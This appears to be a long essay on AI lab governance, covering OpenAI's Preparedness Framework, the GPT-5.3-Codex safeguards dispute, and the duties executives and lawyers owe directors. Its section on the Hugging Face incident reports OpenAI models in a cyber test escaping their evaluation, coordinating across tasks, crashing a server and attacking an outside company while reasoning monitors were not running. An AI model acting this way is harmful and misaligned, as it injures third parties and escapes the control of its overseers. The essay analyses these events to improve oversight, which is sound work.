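In August 2026, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* to "evolve" its Preparedness Framework so that it brings safeguards together across training and deployment. The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, described this as a rewrite already under way. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI added that it was still working on a framework to codify such practices.

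OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework by early December. The delay matters because the company said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company had concluded on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and the framework still had no safeguards for that level.

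OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model "of Sol capability or higher". Sol is GPT-5.6 Sol, released in summer 2026. This trigger is practical because staff can compare a new model with one they already know. But OpenAI announced it in a blog post, and staff must now piece together the rules from a 2025 framework, a 2026 framework and several posts. With this many texts, an executive who wants a narrow reading and an employee who wants a broad one can each more easily find support.

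### Hard cases

GPT-4 Turbo was roughly **a faster, cheaper version of an approved model**. Under OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, a model that the company distils, fine-tunes or compresses from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly. OpenAI gives no such assurance for versions of a model that has already crossed the threshold. The exception also concerns additional safety measures, so it doesn't clearly excuse a team from telling the SAG about the new version.

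Price can affect risk even when capability stays the same. A criminal who could afford a hundred attempts with the old model might afford a thousand with a cheaper one. None of OpenAI's four examples involves cost, so a team could conclude in good faith that a much cheaper model needs no review.

When OpenAI starts letting customers fine-tune a model, the model itself does not change, so a rule based on new models or training compute would not apply, even though customers could train away some of the model's refusals. OpenAI includes fine-tuning in its examples, which is a clear improvement on "material change" alone. Someone still has to decide whether the earlier reports reasonably apply, and that person should not be the manager of the new feature.

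Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India is a precedent for a limited trial abroad. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no exception for small trials or particular countries, so it covers an external trial of a new frontier model even where European rules might not apply. A trial run by a partner is harder to cover, because OpenAI wrote the framework for its own deployments and would need a contract to bind another company that already has the model.

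A rule for which models must be reviewed should depend on what the public can do with a model, whatever the developer calls it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model without a model card, which it published about three weeks later. The company told TechCrunch that it had done safety testing and would publish the card when the model became generally available. The label described how finished Google thought the product was, but it did not change what the public could do with the model.

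OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, its usual safety report. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that OpenAI would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In the same week, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". GPT-4.1 would have fit on its list of earlier examples, which included o3-mini, a small model, and Operator and deep research, products built on existing models.

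### Publishing a report and undergoing a review

The disputes over Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 were about missing documents. A missing system card is a good reason to ask whether a review took place, but it doesn't show that there was none. A company can review a model thoroughly and publish nothing, as Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro suggests. It can also publish a long report on a model that its review board saw too late to influence.

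OpenAI's 2025 promise to publish applies only to frontier models, while its duty to review applies to any deployment with a plausible chance of crossing a threshold, of which frontier models are only one example. So even if OpenAI was right that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model, that would have explained the missing system card without settling whether the SAG had to review the model.

Directors should focus on the review itself and ask when the review board received its evidence, which a system card published on launch day does not show. Outsiders can often check only the published document. That is presumably why SB 53 concentrates on publication, and it explains why the law's first public test concerned the wording of a framework.

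### GPT-5.3-Codex and the meaning of a safeguard rule

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February 2026, was the first model the company treated as High risk in cybersecurity. Within days the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the group found no sign of the safeguards the framework required against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging research or hiding what it can do.

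OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to act for extended periods without human direction. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the SAG. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. The company was confident it had complied with the law.

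The model went through review, and the dispute was over whether one requirement applied to it. Deciding that a requirement doesn't apply is also a coverage decision, and it can have the same effect as hiding a release from the board, because a board that thinks a safeguard is optional may not ask for it.

The critics have the better case on the wording. In the framework's table of cyber rules, the safeguards required for models at the High level include protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" appear in the neighbouring column, where OpenAI describes the risk. But a separate entry on long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities". That could mean every such model or only those that are also autonomous, so OpenAI's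 claim of ambiguity has some basis.

An appendix to the framework makes OpenAI's reading harder to defend. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the arguments that can show OpenAI's safeguards against a misaligned model are adequate. Weak autonomy would then be a way to meet the safeguards requirement, and OpenAI would have to put the evidence in a Safeguards Report for the SAG to assess. Under the reading OpenAI defended in February, weak autonomy meant that it did not need the safeguards at all.

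OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It wrote in the model's system card that it "cannot rule out" High cyber capability, and it applied the stricter category as a precaution. For autonomy, it accepted that the tests had not demonstrated the ability, although it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. According to the same system card, the model's results in simulated network attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Apollo Research, which tested the model for OpenAI, noted that the model's gains might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on a model being unable to do something.

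Some of the evidence supported OpenAI. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage cyberattacks. The disputed safeguards were for large-scale use inside the company, so the public launch alone did not make them necessary. Neither side's statements to Fortune addressed how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model.

No regulator has publicly decided the matter. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who co-wrote the Not For Private Gain report, thought the rules were unambiguous. The Midas Project argued, perhaps more usefully, that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. OpenAI published its interpretation on the same day as the model that depended on it, so nobody outside the company could object before the release.

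The same complaint would be harder to bring now. Since May 2026, OpenAI has presented its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, and that document has no specific rule on misalignment safeguards at the equivalent cyber level. OpenAI could still face a complaint under SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance.

### Harm before release: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and carried out more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) identifies one of the models as the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other as a more capable, unreleased system. The public could not use either model in the form tested. The test used versions without the usual guardrails,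 according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

A rule that requires review only before release would not have covered this test, because it would have applied to the public version of Sol, not the version that attacked Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the incident to a new airplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who were never passengers.

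The Preparedness Framework covers significant agents used internally and selected checkpoints during development, as well as releases. The test is a borderline case, because someone could argue that a model being tested has not been deployed to anyone. OpenAI limited its monitoring in a similar way. It focused on internal deployments and frontier training runs and did not cover all tool use, so the monitors that read a model's written reasoning did not run on the evaluations in this incident.

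Not For Private Gain compiled an account of what OpenAI's staff knew beforehand. Its authors are critics of the company, but they draw largely on details that OpenAI released:

- **May:** a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were communicating with one another. It did not understand the significance.
- **27 June:** staff who were responding to suspicious activity linked it to the evaluation, and advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required".
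- **4 July:** the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible only after this, about a week after the attack.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced its models' role.

Several people at OpenAI therefore had some of the relevant information weeks before the attack. It's unclear how far up the company any of it went. The staff who advised on 27 June that the evaluation could continue were making a safety decision, and the public account does not show whether the SAG or the chief executive heard about it. The warnings, particularly the one in May, look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. The restart on 7 July is harder to excuse, because the agents had already brought down a server by then.

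What the directors knew is even less clear. OpenAI told Fortune that the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was overseeing the company's review of the incident. As of September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, and no later disclosure seems to have settled this. If the committee hears only about covered releases, it could have received every required report without learning about the test.

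California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November 2026. He claims public nuisance and unfair competition, and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. He also alleges that the company's safety promises were deceptive and wants a court to order changes to its practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. These are still only allegations, but the case could produce internal records showing who knew what.

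OpenAI's November rule requires a safety review earlier, before employees can use a model. It might not have helped here, because evaluators may test a model before that review. For this kind of harm, it would be better to require a review the first time a capable model gets tools that could affect outside systems, whatever the company calls the activity. OpenAI's new requirement to monitor training and evaluations that involve tools comes close to that, but monitoring a test does not require anyone to approve it in advance.

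### Three rules for doubtful cases

Even careful wording leaves some cases unclear, so a developer needs a rule for deciding them. It could let management decide, let the lawyers decide, or send every model to review unless the review board grants a written exemption. There seems to be no published study of the drawbacks of these rules, so any comparison must rely on the cases above and on what OpenAI has disclosed about its own process.

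**Management decides.** This is the quickest rule, because managers know what has changed and can approve a new button or a corrected spelling in seconds. The drawback is that the people who want the release also decide whether it gets reviewed. Even honest managers can get this wrong, since a team that has spent months on an "incremental update" will tend to see it as one. OpenAI partly has this problem too, because the SAG settles only the doubtful cases it hears about.

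**Lawyers decide.** Lawyers are usually further from the product team and used to giving reasons in writing. This rule works well for legal thresholds, such as whether a model passed 10²⁶ operations. It works badly for judging whether a change makes a model more dangerous, because lawyers have to rely on engineers to answer that. It also creates a chance for people to misreport legal advice. If legal approval is enough to skip review, an executive's claim to have that approval may be enough too, unless somebody checks. Legal opinions also take time, and a cautious legal department could delay as many releases as a review board would.

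**Every model goes to review unless the review board exempts it in writing.** If the board says nothing, the release waits. Anyone who hears that a model is exempt can ask to see the exemption. Murati could have checked whether the DSB had issued one instead of comparing Altman's account with Kwon's, because neither man could have granted it. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, a written exemption would have recorded OpenAI's interpretation, and the evidence for it, before the release.

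This rule would cause delay and a lot of dull paperwork. If a developer makes 300 changes a year and a reviewer needs an hour to exempt each one, the work takes 300 hours, or a little under two months of one person's working time. That is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The delay could be a bigger problem. If each request sat in a queue for two days, engineers would soon start to bundle changes together or describe them in ways that avoided the queue. Reviewers who approve hundreds of harmless changes may also stop reading closely and miss a harmful one.

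A review board could avoid much of this by exempting classes of change in advance, such as price changes below a set size or website redesigns. Each exemption should describe the change precisely, give the reasons, name the person who approved it and expire after a fixed period. Some full reviews could also be short. OpenAI expects most deployments to need few safeguards beyond those it already has. A developer could release an urgent security fix first and have it reviewed within days.

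OpenAI's recent experience gives some idea of how burdensome stricter safety rules can be, although it concerns monitoring and security more than review. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Since OpenAI accepted that burden after an incident, it could probably also manage to fill in exemption forms as a precaution.

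The written-exemption rule is the best of the three for models that could cause severe harm, mainly because its burden falls on harmless changes and is easy to reduce. It has two weaknesses. First, someone must still tell the review board that a change exists, so a developer also needs an audit that starts from a list of releases. Second, OpenAI's chief executive can act without the SAG and could overrule a refusal to exempt a model. The chief executive would have to do so openly, though, and the directors could ask to see every such case.

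## What executives and company lawyers owe the directors

A written exemption records what the review board decided, but someone still has to tell the directors about it. Executives have a legal duty to keep directors informed. Company lawyers owe their loyalty to the company, which can require them to bypass the chief executive and go to the directors. Courts enforce both duties less strictly than they are written.

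### Five ways a report can mislead

A chief executive's wrong or incomplete account of a safety review could mislead the directors in five ways, shown here with invented examples.

| Kind of report | Example | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing falsehood | The chief executive has read the review board's refusal and tells the directors that it approved the model | A message showing that the refusal arrived before the meeting |
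| Half-truth | "The review board approved it", when it approved only a trial with 500 users | The full decision, next to the exact words the directors heard |
| Omission | The chief executive presents a launch plan without mentioning that a partner has already deployed the model | Proof that the chief executive knew, and an occasion or rule that called for telling the directors |
| Honest misunderstanding | The chief executive takes a friendly meeting with the review board for an approval | Notes from the time, and a prompt correction once the truth came out |
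| Misreport of someone else's view | "Legal says it doesn't need review", when the lawyers had considered only one statute | The original advice, and the adviser's own account of it |

Whether the chief executive lied depends largely on when they learned the truth. They probably lied if the refusal arrived an hour before the meeting. If it arrived an hour after the meeting, the mistake may have been honest, but failing to correct it then would be an omission.

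A misreport of someone else's view can be a lie or a mistake. It deserves its own row because the directors can ask that person what they said. Altman's and Kwon's differing accounts of the advice on GPT-4 Turbo are a dispute of this kind, whatever either man intended.

Written records don't always settle what an executive knew and when. In December 2018 Steve Easterbrook, the chief executive of McDonald's, told a committee of directors about another executive's misconduct, which had happened two years earlier. The minutes noted that nobody had previously reported it to the compliance department. Shareholders who later sued read this as a sign that Easterbrook had known all along and kept quiet. The judge thought the minutes could have been clearer, but took them to mean that an employee had only just come forward. Including the date the employee came forward would have removed the doubt.

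Directors may have to act before they know which kind of report they have received, because establishing what someone knew can take weeks of interviews and the release may be days away. In every case, they have wrong information about whether a model is safe to release. They can postpone the release and ask the review board for its decision without accusing anyone. The chief executive's state of mind matters more when the directors consider discipline.

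Delaware courts give directors considerable room to suspend an executive on unproven reports. In *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*, Laster (2026) ruled for three directors of a New England supermarket company who had suspended its chief executive based on rumours that his lieutenants were preparing an employee walkout. The directors ordered an investigation by a law firm, which did not exonerate him, and fired him after mediation failed. The business judgment rule, under which courts don't second-guess directors' good-faith decisions, protected both the suspension and the firing. These directors had also watched him resist oversight for a long time, so a board with one disputed report would have a weaker case for suspending an executive.

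### The officer's duty to inform

Officers, meaning the chief executive and other senior managers, work at a company every day, while its directors may meet six to ten times a year. Delaware law, which governs the duties of officers at both OpenAI and Anthropic, requires officers to narrow the resulting gap in knowledge by passing information to the directors.

Part of this duty comes from the law of agency. An officer is an agent, and the principal is the company under its directors. The Restatement of Agency, a standard summary of American agency law, says that an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent "knows, has reason to know, or should know" if the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's work. The duty doesn't apply if passing them on would violate a superior duty to someone else. So officers have to volunteer information, and an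 officer who didn't know a fact may still breach this duty if they should have known it.

In *Hampshire Group v. Kuttner* (2010), a Delaware court applied the agency rule to officers but held that they are liable only for gross negligence or disloyalty. An officer who carelessly forgets to mention a failed test has probably breached the duty without owing damages, though the directors could still fire that officer.

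Officers are also fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own, so they owe the board a duty of candour. In *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley* (Valihura, 2020), John Haley, the chief executive of Towers Watson, was negotiating a merger when a large shareholder of the other company showed him a proposal for his pay afterwards. The shareholders who sued alleged that he did not tell his directors about the proposal, which they said would have raised his long-term equity pay from at most $24 million over three years to more than $140 million. The trial court dismissed the claim because it thought a reasonable director would not have found the proposal significant. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal and let the claim go ahead.

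The shareholders' claim required an omission that would have mattered to directors making a decision, not a false statement. A missing safety review would surely matter to directors overseeing a release. But the court was ruling only on allegations, and one was that Haley had more than $100 million at stake in what he left out, so a chief executive who failed to mention a partner's small trial would be harder to sue.

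An officer of OpenAI Group PBC owes a fiduciary duty to that company, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, so it is unclear whether fiduciary law requires the officer to volunteer bad news to the committee.

A company could write this duty into its bylaws. O'Hare (2019) recommends a "Duty to Inform Bylaw" requiring the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to promptly give directors all the information they need to do their job. The word "all" is a weakness because it encourages executives to send directors more documents than they can read. An AI developer might do better with a bylaw that lists a few events, such as a release against the review board's advice, and names the committee that must be told about them.

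### In re McDonald's

David Fairhurst was head of human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. Shareholders alleged that he had let a culture of sexual harassment develop and ignored the signs. Restaurant workers filed complaints with a federal agency in 2016 and 2018, and workers in ten cities went on strike. In November 2018, Fairhurst pulled an employee onto his lap at a party in front of more than thirty colleagues. The company took half his target bonus for the year and gave him a last chance, then fired him after another incident in 2019.

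Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, held that officers have a duty of oversight, rejecting Fairhurst's argument that only directors do. An officer must try in good faith to set up a system for getting the information the job requires, and must deal with red flags or report them upward. Laster reasoned that full-time officers are much better placed to spot problems than directors who meet a few times a year. The duty normally covers only the officer's own area, but any officer could be obliged to report a sufficiently prominent red flag outside it. At an AI developer, a finance chief who learned that the company had skipped a legally required review probably couldn't ignore it on the grounds that it fell outside finance.

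The January 2023 ruling is seriously limited because Laster required bad faith. An officer who notices a warning and misjudges it is not liable. Laster could fairly easily infer that Fairhurst had consciously ignored harassment by others, because Fairhurst had allegedly committed it himself. Most officers who neglect a safety warning will leave less evidence of what they were thinking.

On 1 March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against the directors because they had responded to the red flags, including with new training and outside consultants. The same day he dismissed the rest of the case, including the claim against Fairhurst, because the decision to sue belonged to the company's directors. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2023) wrote that this raised questions about how much weight the January opinion carries as precedent. In practice the directors have to enforce an officer's duty to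 inform them, which they can't do until they learn of a breach.

A 2005 case comes closer to safety review. A federal appeals court let a claim proceed against officers of Tower Air, an airline, who had allegedly done nothing when the company's director of safety told them about maintenance problems. "Lives are on the line," the court wrote. The court was "less sure" about a separate allegation that the officers had failed to tell the directors, and did not decide it. *In re McDonald's* is useful mainly because it addresses officers' failure to inform directors.

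### Whom the company's lawyer represents

A general counsel may talk to the chief executive every day and owe the job to that person, but the counsel's client is the company. In *Duties to Organizational Clients*, Simon (2016) uses the term "Managerialist Fallacy" for confusing the company with its senior managers.

The American Bar Association (ABA) addresses the problem in Model Rule 1.13, a template that states adopt with their own changes. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13 Organization as Client* (2023) works roughly as follows:

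1. The lawyer learns that someone in the company is doing something wrong, plans to, or refuses to do something required. The threshold is high, as *Up the Ladder or Out the Door* points out, because the lawyer must "know" this.
2. The conduct must violate a legal obligation to the company, or be a violation of law that others could attribute to the company. It must also be likely to cause the company substantial injury.
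3. The lawyer must then act in the company's best interest. This normally means going to a higher authority, unless the lawyer reasonably believes that this is unnecessary. An official who innocently misunderstood the law and then accepted the lawyer's advice might be such a case.
4. If the matter is serious enough, the lawyer takes it to the highest authority. The D.C. Bar explains that this is ordinarily the board of directors, though sometimes the law gives that role to the independent directors.
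5. If the highest authority fails to deal with a clear violation of law, and the lawyer reasonably believes that substantial injury to the company is reasonably certain, the lawyer may disclose what is necessary to prevent it. Some places, including Washington, D.C., do not add this permission to their ordinary confidentiality rules.
6. A lawyer who has been fired for reporting must make sure that the highest authority hears about it.

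California's version of the rule matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are both based in San Francisco. It used to permit lawyers to report up and now requires them to, according to the Bar Association of San Francisco's *New Reporting Up Requirements for Attorneys Representing Organizations*. The duty also depends on what a reasonable lawyer would believe about whether the conduct is unlawful and harmful, so a lawyer can't avoid it by declining to draw an obvious conclusion.

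Suppose a general counsel discovers that the chief executive has cited legal advice that nobody gave. A false report to the directors may violate the chief executive's duty to the company, and skipping a review could violate California's SB 53 if the company's published framework required one. But if a colleague has caught the error and sent the model to review, the general counsel could reasonably doubt that substantial injury to the company is likely, and Rule 1.13 might not require any action. The ABA's comments on the rule still allow a lawyer to bring important matters to the directors when the rule doesn't require it. The general counsel should do so here, since the directors may be relying on the same executive's account of other reviews.

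### Part 205 and the developers it reaches

Lawyers for public companies have a second set of duties under the Part 205 rules, which Congress required in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treated the rules as still in force in a 2025 notice.

Part 205 is easier to trigger than the ABA's rule because the lawyer doesn't have to know of a violation. The text published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (2012) requires only credible evidence from which any prudent lawyer would conclude that a material violation is reasonably likely. Violations include a material breach of fiduciary duty, so an officer who deceives the directors could trigger the rule.

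The lawyer first reports to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. The chief legal officer must look into the matter, then either explain why there is no violation or take reasonable steps to get the company to respond. If the lawyer doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, the lawyer then reports to the audit committee, another committee of directors who don't work for the company, or the whole board. A lawyer who reasonably believes that telling the two executives would be futile can go straight to the directors.

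Part 205 has two weak points. First, a junior lawyer satisfies the rule by telling a supervisor, so the information can stop there if the supervisor does nothing. Second, the rule covers only lawyers who deal with the SEC or advise on securities law in connection with filings, plus those who supervise them. That will usually include the general counsel but may well exclude the lawyer who reads the safety framework and advises the product team.

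Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (WGCU, *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*, 2026). Part 205 would have applied to its lawyers somewhat earlier, because the rule also covers companies that have filed a registration statement that has not yet taken effect. It also covers lawyers who serve a subsidiary on a listed parent's behalf, which brings in Google DeepMind through Alphabet and xAI through SpaceX, which listed in June. Lawyers for Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are covered too, since those companies have been public for years.

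OpenAI is the main exception. It submitted a confidential draft registration statement in June 2026 and had not decided when to list, according to ECNS's *OpenAI confidentially files for potential IPO* (2026). The SEC generally distinguishes submitting a draft from filing a statement, so Part 205 probably doesn't cover OpenAI's lawyers yet. Part 205 would cover them from the day OpenAI filed publicly, even if the listing came months later.

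Their reports would then go to the directors of OpenAI Group PBC, assuming that is the company that lists its shares. The SSC would not receive them, because it belongs to the Foundation. Part 205 lets a company set up a special legal compliance committee to receive reports directly, but the committee must belong to the listed company. OpenAI would need its own rule to copy safety-related reports to the SSC. Anthropic has a similar gap, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust is also outside the listed company's board.

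### What General Motors' lawyers knew

General Motors (GM) sold small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while driving, cutting engine power and disabling the airbags. It began recalling them in February 2014, after at least 13 deaths. The company hired Anton Valukas, the chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why it had taken so long. In his *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, Valukas (2014) described eleven years of missteps by engineers, managers and lawyers.

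GM's lawyers had some of the best evidence of the fault because they were defending lawsuits over crashes in which airbags had failed to open. According to Insurance Journal (2014), they also failed to heed warnings that the company could be liable for punitive damages. They handled the cases largely as claims to value and settle. Settlements needed the approval of the general counsel, Michael Millikin, only if they exceeded $5 million, so GM could settle a series of smaller cases about the same fault without any of them reaching him.

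According to DBusiness' *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report*, the directors said Valukas had confirmed that neither Millikin nor the chief executive, Mary Barra, knew of the problem until after the decision to recall the cars. Valukas's firm, Jenner & Block, was already one of GM's outside law firms, so a finding that cleared the people at the top should be treated with some caution. If the finding is right, though, a whole department failed to report the problem upward, which could happen without anyone lying to the chief executive.

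Millikin told the Senate that some of his lawyers "didn't do their jobs" and had left the company (Bloomberg, 2014). Senator Claire McCaskill thought Barra should have fired Millikin too (Los Angeles Times, *CEO Mary Barra defends GM as senators rip legal team's work on recalls*, 2014). Under the later McDonald's ruling, Millikin's ignorance would not have been a complete defence, because a chief legal officer must try in good faith to set up a system for gathering legal information. But he had such a system, and choosing its threshold badly falls well short of bad faith.

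An ACC Docket article for in-house lawyers partly defends GM's legal staff. Their committees existed mainly to evaluate claims and forecast settlements, and only some of the lawyers thought they were also supposed to look for safety trends. The article also questions whether Valukas showed there was a trend they could have detected. That is a fair warning about hindsight, but the defense is less convincing on punitive damages, which juries generally award for reckless or deliberate conduct. Even a lawyer whose only task was to forecast costs had a good reason to tell Millikin that a jury might award punitive damages against GM.

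Part 205 was in force for most of those eleven years and doesn't seem to have helped. Lawyers who defend crash lawsuits don't usually advise on securities filings. AI developers' lawyers handle complaints and lawsuits about harm from models, and they could miss a pattern in the same way. A developer should escalate those cases according to the type of harm, regardless of settlement cost, and send copies to the review board.

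### Legal opinions and safety judgments

A lawyer can give a legal opinion that the framework does not require review after reading the rules and learning a few facts about the model. But a model can be worth a week of testing even if no written rule covers it, so deciding that review is unnecessary takes a safety judgment about what the model might do. Legal training is little help with that judgment.

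A legal opinion that someone will use to skip a review should be in writing, name the model and the rules considered, and state the facts the lawyer assumed. Those facts matter because a lawyer who is told that a model is "just a faster version" will answer on that basis. The opinion should also go directly to the review board. At OpenAI it would only be advice, since the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) settles doubtful cases. Informal legal advice is fine for most other purposes, and colleagues would stop asking general counsels quick questions if every answer took a memo.

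A general counsel should not tell colleagues, formally or informally, that a review is unnecessary for safety, because they may give the remark more weight than the lawyer's knowledge of the model deserves. The opposite advice is much less dangerous. If a general counsel says "you don't have to review this, but I would," the company loses a few days at worst.

### What privilege hides, and from whom

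Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential legal advice from opponents in court and other outsiders. The privilege belongs to the company, so an executive can't normally use it to keep advice from the directors. Under Part 205, lawyers who report evidence of a violation to officers or directors do not reveal client confidences. Delaware courts recognise some exceptions to directors' access, such as when the advice went to a special committee with its own lawyers or when the director seeking it has openly become the company's opponent.

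OpenAI's structure again complicates matters, because the SSC's members sit on the board of a different legal entity from the one that asked for the advice. Courts often treat a parent and its subsidiary as joint clients, which would probably protect advice the two share. A written agreement made before any dispute would be safer, and it would remove an excuse for management to delay.

Outside assessors are in a much worse position. If OpenAI showed legal advice to METR, one of the organisations now working inside the company, an opponent in court could argue that OpenAI had given up its privilege over that advice. OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to worry about this while California's attorney general is suing the company. An assessor who asks why a model skipped review may therefore learn only that lawyers advised on the question.

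A developer can avoid most of this problem by keeping legal advice separate from its safety records. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn* (1981) that privilege protects what people tell their lawyers and what the lawyers reply, but not the underlying facts. Whether the review board saw a model is such a fact. If the board records each exemption and its safety reasons in an ordinary document, and keeps the legal advice in another, assessors can read the safety reasons without seeing the advice.

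A company can also choose to disclose privileged work. GM marked the Valukas report "Privileged and Confidential", then gave it to regulators and Congress, as Michigan Public (2014) reported. A federal judge later ruled that the notes of Valukas's interviews remained protected. Although the ruling concerned only one investigation, it suggests that a developer can sometimes share findings without handing over all the underlying material.

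### Whether formal duties make people guarded

Executives may tell lawyers less if they know the lawyers might have to report them. Lawyers may qualify their advice so heavily that it is no longer useful, and both may switch from email to phone calls. The GM inquiry partly supports this objection. Valukas found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. People who fear lawsuits can stop recording the information a review board needs.

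The objection is weaker where it assumes that executives have a right to confidentiality. The company is the client, so an executive who tells the general counsel about a skipped review has no right to keep it from the directors. Simon criticises the usual case for confidentiality when the client is an organisation, and considers Rule 1.13 irrelevant at best to the basic analysis of a lawyer's loyalty. The duties are also narrower than the objection suggests, because Rule 1.13 and the McDonald's ruling leave plenty of room for doubts, half-formed worries and honest errors.

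Some guardedness in what executives write would be an improvement. An executive who writes "the lawyers considered SB 53 but not our own framework" is more careful, and tells the reader more, than one who writes "legal says it's fine". The main harm would be to early discussion, where engineers need to speculate about what might go wrong without writing every sentence as if a judge will read it. A developer can protect that discussion by requiring formal records for only a few kinds of statement, mainly approvals, exemptions and claims about what the lawyers or the review board decided. These statements are short, and the people who make them should be able to name their sources.

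## What can be learned from reports that disagree

After Mira Murati asked Jason Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo, she had two conflicting accounts and no quick way to find out which was right. She could still make a sensible decision with only a rough idea of how likely it was that the lawyers had exempted the model and how bad it would be to skip a review the company should have held.

### A worked example

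Suppose the chief executive tells a manager that the lawyers have exempted a model. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody seems to have measured how often executives misreport legal advice.

Before anyone speaks, the manager puts the chance of a real exemption at 60%. If there is one, the chief executive reports it 95% of the time. If there isn't, the chief executive reports one anyway 30% of the time, because of dishonesty, wishful thinking or a muddled memory. In 1,000 such cases:

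- The exemption is real in 600, and the chief executive reports it in 570 of them.
- There is no exemption in 400, and the chief executive reports one in 120 of them.

So the chief executive tells the manager of an exemption 690 times, and the exemption is real in 570 of those cases. Hearing this from the chief executive raises the manager's belief that there is an exemption from 60% to about 83%.

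Now the manager asks the lawyer directly. The lawyer denies a real exemption 5% of the time, perhaps after misunderstanding the question, and denies a non-existent one 95% of the time. That gives 28.5 denials in the 570 cases with a real exemption and 114 in the 120 cases without one. After a denial, the chance that the exemption is real is 28.5 out of 142.5, or 20%.

The manager also has to weigh the harm of wrongly skipping a review against the burden of holding one. If the harm is 20 times as great, skipping makes sense only when the chance that no exemption exists is below 5%. Given the chief executive's word alone, that chance is about 17%, which is too high even before the lawyer says anything. The chief executive's word would be enough only if the chief executive claimed an exemption in less than 7.5% of cases where none existed.

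Calling the lawyer is still worthwhile, because a confirmation would cut the chance that there is no exemption to about 1%, and the manager could then skip the review. If the manager calls first and runs a review only after a denial, the average cost is about 0.4, compared with 1 for reviewing every time.

The least realistic number is probably the 5% chance that the lawyer would deny a real exemption. A lawyer who regrets giving casual advice has a reason to deny it. If the lawyer denied real exemptions 30% of the time, a denial would cancel out the chief executive's claim and return the manager's estimate of the chance of an exemption to 60%. The manager should still send the model to review, since the remaining 40% chance of no exemption is far above the 5% threshold for review. Murati could therefore have been right to send GPT-4 Turbo to the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) even if Kwon's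 memory was faulty.

The example assumes, in the chief executive's favor, that a real legal exemption would justify skipping review. Under OpenAI's present framework, an exemption would not be a good enough reason to skip it.

### How bias removes detail

The manager had to guess how often the chief executive makes false claims. Economists have studied what determines the value of statements from someone with a stake in the decision, starting with *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, an adviser knows something that a decision maker doesn't and can say anything without penalty, and the decision maker can't check what the adviser says. Both know that the adviser wants a somewhat different decision than the decision maker does.

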